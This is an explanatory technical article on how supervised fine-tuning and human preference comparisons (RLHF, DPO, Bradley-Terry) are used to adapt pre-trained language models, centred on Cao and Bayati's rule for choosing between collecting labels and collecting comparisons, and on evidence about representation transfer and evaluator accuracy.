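# Human preference comparisons in the supervised fine-tuning of pre-trained language models

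## Pre-trained models, supervised fine-tuning and human comparisons

A human preference comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models collect tens of thousands of these judgments and train on them. They usually do this late in a model's development, after it has learned from a very large body of general text and a smaller set of examples that people wrote to show the desired behaviour. Written examples and comparisons both take paid human time, so anyone adapting an existing model to a new task has to choose how much of each to collect, and which to collect first. Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, proposed a short rule for that choice, based on how much of what the model has already learned still fits the new task.

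### Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's weights over a very large corpus so that the token which really comes next gets a high probability. To produce text, a program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. If π stands for the model, the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product with one factor per token:

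π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, attribute these models' world knowledge and fluency to pre-training, but add that the models often handle instructions badly. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kinds described below, answered with Bush's name and his dates of office, then stopped.

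Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step from one to the other. People assemble pairs of a prompt x and a response y that they want the model to imitate, and developers continue training on those pairs. The response is the label for its prompt, and for a language model such a label is also called a demonstration. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, describe the procedure as maximum likelihood: training raises the log probability of the demonstrations, which is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss

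L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. At each position, the model conditions on the demonstrator's previous tokens rather than its own, which is called teacher forcing. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pre-training but different data.

The loss measures how closely the model imitates one particular response, token by token, so the model gets no credit for an equally good reply in other words. A model's outputs can improve while its loss gets worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the pre-trained model GPT-3 that follows instructions. After one pass through the demonstrations, the loss on held-out demonstrations was already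 getting worse, but the team trained for 16 passes because more passes kept improving the ratings that people gave to the outputs.

### Representation and head

Cao and Bayati's rule depends on cutting a model in two. They write its prediction for an input x as

f(⟨θ, φ(x)⟩).

Here φ(x) is the representation, a list of s numbers that the model computes from the input. The head parameters θ are s weights, one for each number. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The fixed function f converts this total into a prediction. The simplest case in Cao and Bayati is a linear model with a great many input features, of which only s matter. In that case, φ picks out the features that matter, θ holds their coefficients, and f leaves the total unchanged.

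A language model loosely fits this form. The network's last layer outputs a vector, which corresponds to φ(x), and an "unembedding" layer turns that vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. The head is therefore a table of weights with one row per token, and f converts the scores into probabilities. Cao and Bayati prove their main results for sparse linear models, not for networks of this kind.

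Practitioners do swap heads, though. To build a model that scores responses, Ouyang and colleagues removed the unembedding layer from their fine-tuned language model and trained the result to output a single number. The scorer starts from the representation the network learned as a language model, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights that compute φ along with the head. The formula describes only how a model computes its output, so it doesn't tell us whether φ can stay fixed during training.

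### Labels and comparisons

Suppose the prompt comes from someone who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. To get a label, a developer asks a person to write the reply that the model should have given. This reply, a few sentences written from scratch, then goes into the SFT loss above. To get a comparison, the developer shows the person two finished replies, and the person only has to say which is better. In a pair from Lambert, one reply tells the user that they will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests doing a single run-through and choosing one or two points to get across, and tells the user that they can then rest.

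Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But a comparison carries much less information, because it yields one binary answer, which may be wrong, whereas a demonstration specifies every token of a good reply. Evaluators can produce more comparisons for their effort by ranking several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had each evaluator rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. But those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into one dataset as if independent, the scoring model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together.

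To learn from comparisons one needs a formula that connects them to quality. Nearly all the work in this area uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = logistic(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

with logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73 percent of the choices, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality.

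Cao and Bayati use the same curve, with the gap divided by an expertise parameter γ that is smaller for more reliable evaluators. In their model, a candidate's score is its closeness to a true answer, so every comparison has a correct outcome, whereas the reward in language-model training is whatever the evaluators' choices imply. Ouyang and colleagues claim alignment only with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. For the panicking speaker, it is not obvious that a true reply exists.

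### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons a standard part of language-model training. It has three stages, and InstructGPT is the classic example.

The process begins with SFT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. Next, evaluators ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, most of the outputs coming from the fine-tuned models, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other, the loss for a pair is −log logistic(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is simply the Bradley-Terry formula fitted by maximum likelihood. In the last stage the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Rafailov and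 colleagues write the objective of this stage as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed reference model π_ref, here the SFT model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses like those the SFT model produces. Its scores are unreliable for very different responses, and a language model trained hard to maximize them can collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

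Ouyang and colleagues' evaluators most preferred the outputs of the model trained on comparisons, followed by those of the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 without one. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is good evidence that comparisons improve a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. It does not show whether comparisons are a better use of money than more demonstrations, because the top model was trained on the demonstrations plus a larger set of comparison prompts, and spending the same amount on more demonstrations might also have helped.

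Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximizes the objective above is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

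r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but the two models' probabilities. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of π* gives the DPO loss for a pair:

L_DPO = −log logistic( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

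Training usually starts with π equal to π_ref. Both logarithms are then zero, so the model gives each response an equal probability of being preferred, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. With β at 0.1, raising the log probability of y⁺ by 5 and lowering that of y⁻ by 5 produces an implied reward gap of 1 and reduces the loss on the pair to 0.31.

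The reference model stays frozen throughout training, and the loss measures every change relative to it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO keeps the KL penalty of RLHF only through this model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference whenever they have it. If they have only someone else's comparisons and not the model that wrote the responses, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that. So even DPO, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens to supervised learning, normally follows a round of supervised fine-tuning.

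Lambert groups RLHF and DPO together as preference fine-tuning. He describes it as one part of current practice, along with SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Cao and Bayati's rule

Cao and Bayati analyse a two-stage framework. A supervised stage learns φ and a first estimate of θ from noisy labels. A comparison stage then refines θ with φ held fixed, without an intermediate reward model. Each comparison is between two candidate predictions, and the answer directly updates the estimate of θ and helps to decide the next question.

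In the closing discussion of their paper they apply this to supervised fine-tuning. The pre-trained model takes over the job of the supervised stage and supplies a representation φ together with initial parameters θ₀. What happens next depends on the new task:

- If φ remains the same for the new task, go directly to the second stage and collect human comparisons to align the model.
- If φ also needs adaptation, first update it by training on a combination of newly collected and existing noisy-labelled data, with techniques such as transfer learning. Then actively acquire human comparisons in the adapted representation.

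Earlier in the paper, they explain that when φ carries over, comparisons can refine θ even if they reflect a somewhat different objective from the one the model first learned. They add that the comparisons that follow are still useful when φ has to change, if label noise is high.

Cao and Bayati discuss all this in one paragraph, as an implication of their theory and a way their framework can fit into SFT. They did not test it on a language model. In their experiments, they predicted the funding of Kickstarter campaigns, simulated the theory on synthetic data, and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge numbers of points. They used language models only in the Kickstarter work, as evaluators choosing between two sets of predictions, and did not fine-tune any.

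The first branch also departs from the practice described above. InstructGPT went through SFT before people compared its outputs, and DPO preferably uses an SFT model as its reference. The rule would skip SFT whenever φ fits. Lambert, by contrast, holds that RLHF needs a strong starting point. The rambling continuation about the president in 2006 suggests a reason, since an evaluator would have little basis for choosing between two outputs like that. A model that produces such outputs may have a good φ and a poor head, in which case the rule calls for comparisons that would be hard to make. Or its φ may be at fault, in which case it belongs in the second branch. Cao and Bayati give no test for distinguishing the two cases.

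Anyone who wants to use the rule on a language model has to know what a new task inherits in φ and θ₀. They also have to know when the next hour of human time is better used for comparisons than for further labels. Cao and Bayati give a condition for this that weighs the noise in the labels against the accuracy of the comparisons. Anyone using the rule also needs a way to recognise when φ no longer fits and must change first.

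## What a new task inherits from a pre-trained model

A new task can inherit two things from a pre-trained model: the representation φ and the starting head weights θ₀. Both carry over when the task keeps the same kind of output and changes only which outputs are better. Suppose a developer wants a chat model to give shorter answers. The model can already answer, and its unembedding layer already turns φ into sensible words, so training only has to change which words the model picks. The last stage of InstructGPT also reused both parts, since OpenAI's team started it from the SFT model, including its head.

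Reward models usually inherit only φ. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports that developers commonly initialize the new scoring head with random weights, so the head must be learned entirely from the comparisons.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes an experiment in which neither inheritance was enough. Yang and Park trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, never with its coordinates, so a model had to infer something like a map from the statements. In one set of runs, no statement connected a city in the Americas with a city anywhere else. The models formed two separate maps, and the data hardly constrained where one lay relative to the other. Yang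 and Park then fine-tuned these models on a new task, computing the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The training questions stayed within one group of cities, and the test questions mixed the two. In 30 runs, accuracy on the mixed questions never exceeded 0.20. Supplying the missing cross-group statements after pre-training did not help, because the two maps blurred into each other without merging. The old head could still output digits, but φ contained no common map from which to compute them.

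θ₀ can't carry over to a new task unless φ does too. Each head weight multiplies one coordinate of φ, so it has meaning only relative to those coordinates. If one rotates φ without rotating θ to match, the old weights multiply the wrong numbers, although rotating both together would leave every prediction the same. A large change to φ therefore means that the developer loses θ₀ as well. In the second branch of Cao and Bayati's rule, the training that adapts φ also has to refit the head before anyone collects comparisons.

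### Why a shared representation saves data

Reusing φ saves data because it leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, proved a bound for T source tasks with n₁ labelled examples each, followed by one new task with n₂ examples. All the tasks share a linear φ that compresses d input features into s. Each task has its own θ, and its labels are ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ plus noise with standard deviation σ. The learner fits φ and all the source heads together by least squares, freezes φ, and then fits only the new head. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected excess error on the new task is at most

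σ² × [ s·d / (c·n₁·T) + s / n₂ ].

The first term is the error from learning φ, an s × d matrix, from the pooled source examples. The constant c measures how well the source inputs cover the directions in which the new task's inputs vary. The second term is the error from an ordinary regression with s unknown weights, each of which adds about σ²/n₂. A regression from scratch would have d unknown coefficients and an error of about σ²·d/n₂.

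If 10,000 input features are compressed to 20 and we want each term to be 0.1σ², the new task needs about 200 labels, compared with 100,000 from scratch. But the source tasks need about two million labels in total if c is 1, for example 50,000 for each of 40 tasks. The person with the new task still benefits, because somebody else has already learned φ. A developer who downloads a pre-trained model is in the same position.

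Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the argument to other losses and to nonlinear representations, including deep networks. For yes-or-no labels and a linear φ, they found that with plentiful source data the excess error on a new task with m examples scales as √(s/m), compared with √(d/m) for a learner that ignores the source tasks. The square roots make these rates different from those of Du and colleagues, but the number of examples needed to reach a given error still falls by the same factor of about d/s. Similarly, if evaluators beat chance by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed in Cao and Bayati's comparison stage grows in proportion to s and does not depend on d.

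All of this requires diverse source tasks. Suppose φ has two features and every source task uses only the first, with heads such as (1, 0) and (2, 0). The second feature then has no effect on any source label, so no amount of source data can reveal it, and a new task with head (0, 1) would inherit nothing useful. Du and colleagues rule this out by requiring the source heads to cover all s directions about evenly. If the heads are the columns of a matrix, the square of its smallest singular value must be at least of order T/s. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure the same property by a number ν, and the part of the bound that comes from learning φ is proportional to 1/ν.

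It is hard to say whether language-model pre-training is diverse in this sense. Du and colleagues remark that the classes of one many-class problem can serve as separate tasks. Next-token prediction is such a problem, with one class per token, so the condition would be that the rows of the unembedding table spread over all the directions of φ. This seems plausible with tens of thousands of tokens, but the remark assumes squared loss and the rest of their set-up, so it is only an analogy for a language model. Both theorems also assume that the new task shares φ with the old ones. They show how much the first branch of the rule can save when it applies, but do not help in deciding whether it applies.

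### How full fine-tuning can damage inherited features

The learners in those theorems freeze φ. Developers more often train all the weights, reasonably expecting features adapted to the task to be better than unchanged ones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how this can go wrong. Test inputs are "in distribution" if they are of the same kind as the training data and "out of distribution" if they are not.

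They analysed a two-layer linear model, f(x) = θ·Bx, in which the matrix B computes the features. For one training example (x, y), a gradient step of size η on the squared error changes B by

ΔB = 2η · (y − θ·Bx) · θxᵀ.

The quantity in the brackets is the model's current error. A random head makes large errors at the start, so training begins to change B while θ is still poor, even if B was already right. The factor xᵀ confines this change to directions that the training inputs span. If an input u is orthogonal to all of them, xᵀu is zero and the features Bu do not change. But the head adjusts to the changed features of the training inputs, so when a user later supplies an input like u, the head no longer matches its features.

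Suppose, for example, that inputs are two-dimensional and the true answer is y = x₁ + x₂. Suppose also that pre-training has found the correct single feature, with weights b = (1, 1), so the correct head is θ = 1. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1. The test input is (0, 1), whose correct answer is also 1.

Linear probing leaves b alone and solves θ × 1 = 1, so the test prediction is correct. Full fine-tuning from θ₀ = 0 moves θ and b₁ together and never touches b₂. With very small steps, the difference b₁² − θ² keeps its starting value throughout training, here 1, because θ² and b₁² always grow at the same rate. Training ends when θ·b₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and θ ≈ 0.79. The model now fits its training example perfectly and predicts θ·b₂ ≈ 0.79 on the test input. The same calculation covers other starting points:

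| Inherited feature b | What is trained | Final b | Final θ | Prediction at (0, 1); truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | head only | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | everything, from θ₀ = 0 | (1.27, 1) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| (1, 1) | everything, from θ₀ = 2 | (0.55, 1) | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| (0.5, 1) | head only | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | everything, from θ₀ = 0 | (1.06, 1) | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Early stopping would not fix the test predictions in the second and third rows. From θ₀ = 0 the prediction rises from 0 to 0.79, and from θ₀ = 2 it falls from 2 to 1.82, so neither run passes through the correct value of 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result, a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error that holds throughout training.

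In the last two rows, where the inherited feature is poor, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing. Linear probing has to double the head to fit the training example, which also doubles the test prediction, whereas full fine-tuning corrects the faulty weight. Its test prediction is so close to 1 partly because of the numbers I chose, but the direction of the result is fairly general, so preserving inherited features is a good idea only when they are good.

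The table also suggests a remedy, which is to train the head alone before unfreezing the other weights. In the two-dimensional case with the good feature, probing ends at θ = 1 with no error left, so b does not change in the second step. In a real network some error remains, but much less than with a random head.

Kumar and colleagues tried all three methods on image classifiers, with six training datasets and ten test sets that departed from them in some way, such as photographs and paintings after training on sketches. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

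| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Probing's average lead of seven points over full fine-tuning out of distribution varied widely between test sets. It was 24 points on the sketches and under 3 on two other test sets, while full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely imitate their training data. Full fine-tuning also did better, by 71 percent to 66, when the team used features from a weaker pre-trained model.

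They also tested the mechanism by measuring how far the features of individual images moved. On a dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 in distribution and 0.0167 out of distribution. In-distribution features moved more, as the linear model predicts, but the difference was far from the model's all-or-nothing pattern. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both figures to about 0.001. The experiments therefore support probing first more strongly than they support the linear model's exact explanation of how full fine-tuning does damage.

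### Evidence from language models

Those are older results on images, from networks that received a new head for each task. Reward models are the nearest equivalent in language, since they too start with a random head. The team behind *Regularizing Hidden States* report that such a head distorts inherited features in preference learning as well. Their fix is to keep the old language-model head next to the new reward head and train both on the same features, with the loss

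L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_reg,

where L_reg rewards the model for remaining able to generate text and α sets the balance. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives two reasons why probing first protects features in language models. Better initial predictions leave smaller errors to correct. Probing also lengthens the head vector, so that a smaller movement of the features is enough to change the output by a given amount.

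Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly studied the related question of how far the inherited φ limits what full fine-tuning can achieve. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that a pre-trained model already encodes, such as which continent a place belongs to, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, so that every European place maps to "crab" and every Asian one to "zebra". They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and evaluated the model on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can label Munich correctly only by using information it had before fine-tuning.

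Mehri and Schütze ran this on eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on 70 relations. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from each model's internal vectors. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with later success on unseen cases at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for the size of the relation, the frequency of its subjects in pre-training text, and the model's ability to state the original facts. So a model may recall a fact reliably and still be unable to build on it if φ does not represent the fact in a form that a linear head can use. Since they trained all the weights, we cannot tell from their result whether freezing φ would have worked better.

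Yang and Park's main experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. They pre-trained 278 of their small city models, this time on statements that mixed the two groups freely, and varied only the random seed. The final pre-training losses all fell within a 5 percent band, but after full fine-tuning on the angle task, accuracy on cross-group questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on questions like the training ones was 0.89, which gave little indication of the poor cross-group results. The models whose weights changed least tended to generalize best, consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theory, but the correlation was only −0.40.

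To test whether φ was responsible, Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal vectors of a good one. After fine-tuning, their cross-group accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07, even though their outputs came to agree more closely with the good model's. A similar transfer in Pythia-160M, a small real language model, raised accuracy on unfamiliar questions that require chaining two facts from 0.256 to 0.403. These are small models, and the method needs a better model to copy from, which a developer with a new task seldom has. Still, it is hard to explain why copying vectors helped more than copying outputs unless φ itself matters.

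Yang and Park also penalized changes to the representation φ during fine-tuning. Models with a good φ still learned the task, but models with a poor φ now failed even on questions like those in the training set. Holding φ steady prevents the superficial fit that full fine-tuning would have produced, but it does not fix a poor representation.

Two further studies suggest that preserving parts of a pre-trained model can matter as much as changing others. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) examines a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The model was fine-tuned on one problem and tested on the same problem with all coefficients reversed. It did best on the reversed problem when fine-tuning had updated only the value matrix, which sets what each attended token contributes. Updating every parameter, even with an added loss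 meant to preserve learning from examples, gave low error on the trained problem and higher error on the reversed one. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large models the same new information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, which changes no weights. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. This fits the idea that fine-tuning uses inherited abilities poorly, though it does not show that distorted features are the reason.

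### What preference training changes inside a model

Cao and Bayati's comparison stage refines θ and holds φ fixed. RLHF and DPO impose no such restriction. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used activation patching to investigate where in a language model the effects of these methods occur. In this technique, a researcher copies internal vectors from one model into another and observes the output.

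The two models were Llama-3.2-1B, a pre-trained model with a billion parameters and 16 layers, and its instruction-tuned version. Chaudhury took 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better one. For each pair he computed the margin, meaning how much more probable the preferred response was than the rejected one under the base model. He then replaced the base model's vectors at a single layer with the tuned model's and computed the margin again. Replacing vectors in the middle layers raised the margin most, while replacing them in early or late layers had little effect. Keeping only the four strongest directions of variation in the tuned vectors reproduced nearly the whole gain. He concludes that alignment is localized and low-dimensional, at least in some models.

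The study covers only one pair of models, and its report is too inconsistent for the results to be strong evidence. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned but labels a figure as DPO, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of comparisons from that of demonstrations. A regression meant to identify the important layers selected only layer 8, with a coefficient of −0.18. Taken literally, a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. Chaudhury also reports the share of variance in the four directions as about 15 percent in the text and 98.6 percent in a table. The weak effect of late layers is also odd. A transformer computes its output from its last hidden vectors, so copying those in full should transfer nearly everything that the tuned model does differently.

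Even if the finding holds up, it would not show that preference training leaves φ unchanged, because the middle layers help compute φ and the head comes after them. A change confined to a few directions in layer 8 is a small change to the representation, whereas Cao and Bayati's first branch assumes no change. Patching also locates effects rather than weight updates, so training could alter weights in layer 3 and the effects could show up most clearly in layer 8.

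### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers disagree more broadly about how much any of this later training adds. The 2023 LIMA paper popularized the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that alignment tuning mostly brings out what pre-training has already supplied. If the hypothesis is right, φ will usually fit a new conversational task, and the first branch of the rule should usually apply.

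According to *Foundations of Large Language Models*, if a model acquired a broad ability to follow instructions during pre-training, a small fine-tuning set may be enough to activate it. If not, developers need a large and varied set. In support of the small set, the book mentions that a model fine-tuned on mathematics data does not necessarily give only mathematical answers afterwards, though one might expect it to if it had learned only the mapping in those examples. But developers often do not know exactly what was in the pre-training data, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning taught an ability or activated one the model already had.

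Mehri and Schütze's results favour the hypothesis in one respect, since what their models could learn to generalize depended heavily on what φ already made readable. Yang and Park's models failed to join two maps that pre-training had kept separate, which also favours the hypothesis. However, neither experiment used human comparisons, and both concern facts and relations more than tone, helpfulness or the other qualities that evaluators usually judge.

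Yang and Park's work also counts against a stronger version of the hypothesis, that tuning barely changes a model's internals. Their poorest models changed the most during fine-tuning and generalized the least. Training can therefore change the representation substantially while adding little of lasting use. A developer who follows the first branch because "it was all there already" would need φ to contain the right information and to remain unchanged, which ordinary full fine-tuning on comparisons does not guarantee.

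## How accurate human comparisons are

Both branches of Cao and Bayati's rule end with people choosing between outputs, so the rule works only if those choices carry information about which output is better. Cao and Bayati describe the evaluator with a random utility model. Each candidate setting of the head parameters θ has a utility on an input x, which is highest when its prediction is right:

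u_x(θ) = −|prediction with θ − true prediction|.

The evaluator perceives this utility with a random error ξ, as u_x(θ) + ξ, and picks the candidate that seems better. The errors for the two candidates are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose spread is the expertise parameter γ. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap divided by γ:

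P(correct choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/γ)),

where the gap is the difference between the two true utilities. With γ = 1, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent correct choices and a gap of 0.2 gives 55 percent. Only the ratio matters, so an evaluator with γ = 0.1 reaches 88 percent at a gap of 0.2. The formula never goes below 50 percent. An evaluator in this model can be unreliable, but can't lean towards the wrong answer.

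### Which pairs are hard to compare

The gap depends on where the true value lies as well as on the distance between the candidates. Suppose the true value is 100. Candidates of 95 and 105 miss it by the same amount, so the gap is zero and the choice between them is random. Candidates of 98 and 108 are just as far apart, but they miss by 2 and 8, so the gap is 6. In general, if the candidates are Δ apart and their midpoint is a distance m from the truth, the gap is the smaller of 2m and Δ.

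Accuracy therefore falls towards chance when the options are too alike, because the gap can't exceed Δ. It also falls when the midpoint approaches the truth, however far apart the options are. A successful search inevitably moves the midpoint towards the truth, so it then has to repeat comparisons many times.

The accuracy-decay rate κ measures how quickly this happens. Cao and Bayati assume that, near the truth, the gap is at least λ·m^κ, where λ is positive and 0 < κ ≤ 1. A smaller κ is better. If λ/γ is 1 and the midpoint is 0.01 from the truth, an evaluator is right 50.2 percent of the time with κ = 1, 52.5 percent with κ = 0.5, and about 73 percent with κ close to 0. The absolute-error utility above has κ = 1, the worst value the assumption allows, so a lower κ requires people to be more sensitive to small errors than that utility implies.

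Cao and Bayati defend the upper limit of 1 for κ by imagining an evaluator who knows only one noisy label and picks the candidate closer to it. This evaluator beats chance by an amount proportional to m, which corresponds to κ = 1. They argue that a person who knows the subject should do at least as well. That is a reasonable expectation, though some people will surely fall short of it on some subjects.

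Comparisons can also become hard when both options are far from the truth. For example, someone may struggle to say whether an ordinary family car is worth $400,000 or $500,000, because both figures are absurd. Under the absolute-error utility, candidates that miss by 6 and 7 are as easy to compare as candidates that miss by 1 and 2, so this effect requires a utility that levels off as the error grows. Cao and Bayati's example is u(θ) = 1/2 − 1/(1 + exp(−|θ|)), with the truth at zero. If γ is 0.1, the evaluator chooses correctly between 1 and 2 about 82 percent of the time, but between 6 and 7 only 50.4 percent of the time.

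### Errors that a comparison removes and errors it keeps

Cao and Bayati illustrate the model with a manufacturer who wants to know what buyers would pay for an electric vehicle. The price depends on about 50 attributes, such as battery range and charging speed, of which five to eight really matter. The labels come from surveys and sales records, and they are noisy. People round to figures like $40,000 or $45,000 and anchor on prices they saw recently. They also misread details such as "300-mile range" and price a different car from the one described. Sales prices also include promotions, financing and trade-ins, which are unrelated to the attributes.

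In the comparison stage, a manager sees one configuration and two predictions, such as $52,000 and $41,000, and judges which is more plausible. Cao and Bayati argue that this removes rounding and anchoring because the manager never has to produce a figure. A manager who misreads the range will still misread it in the same way when comparing.

Suppose a car's true value is $43,000 and γ is $3,000. If the predictions are $52,000 and $41,000, the manager picks the better one 91 percent of the time. If they are $46,000 and $44,000, the manager picks the better one only 66 percent of the time. Now suppose the manager misreads the range and believes that the car is worth $50,000. The manager then has a 91 percent chance of picking $52,000 over $41,000, and repeating the comparison only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

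In a remark, Cao and Bayati allow for personal bias by adding a constant to the utility of both candidates. This constant is harmless because it cancels in the comparison, but a bias in the manager's estimate of the true value does not cancel. Anchoring may be a bias of this kind. A manager who has just seen a rival's car at $50,000 could well find $52,000 more plausible than $41,000 without ever naming a price. This example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how much anchoring remains when people compare prices instead of naming them.

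### The Mechanical Turk study

To measure these quantities in people, Cao and Bayati recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker looked at a square containing scattered points. One group estimated the number of points, while the other chose which of two numbers was closer. For a square with 32 points, the options were 55 and 35. A square with 36 points was harder because the options, 45 and 25, were off by similar amounts, 9 and 11. There were 50 tasks and 500 answers in all.

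Cao and Bayati fitted the curve

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ̃·m^κ)),

where m is the distance from the midpoint of the two options to the true count and λ̃ is λ divided by γ. Averaged over 500 resamples of the data, the estimates were κ = 0.328 and λ̃ = 0.132. The typed answers gave a label noise σ of about 29.7.

The fitted accuracy is low at every distance because the scale is so small. It is 53 percent at a distance of 1 point, 57 percent at 10 points (where m^κ is 2.13 and the exponent is 0.28), and 60 percent at 30 points. For the square with 32 points, the curve predicts only 58 percent accuracy in choosing between 55 and 35, although the choice looks easy. The low κ of 0.328 means only that accuracy changes little with distance.

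These estimates are also imprecise. The reported variance of κ is 0.061, a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the data are compatible with most of the range from 0 to 1. Putting the two average estimates into the curve is an approximation, because κ and λ̃ probably vary together across resamples. The units are also somewhat uncertain, because Cao and Bayati at one point describe the typed answers as percentages of an area.

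The estimate of σ has a different problem. Its formula adds up squared differences between each answer and the true count:

σ² = Σ(answer − true count)² / (N − 1).

If workers tend to miscount in the same direction, the formula counts that as noise. For example, answers that average 20 too low, with a scatter of 22 around that average, give a σ of 29.7. Collecting more labels would reduce the effect of the scatter but not the average error of 20. The larger σ also makes comparisons look like the better purchase, although the same miscounting could mislead people who compare. Someone who sees 25 points where there are 36 will choose 25 over 45, although 45 is closer.

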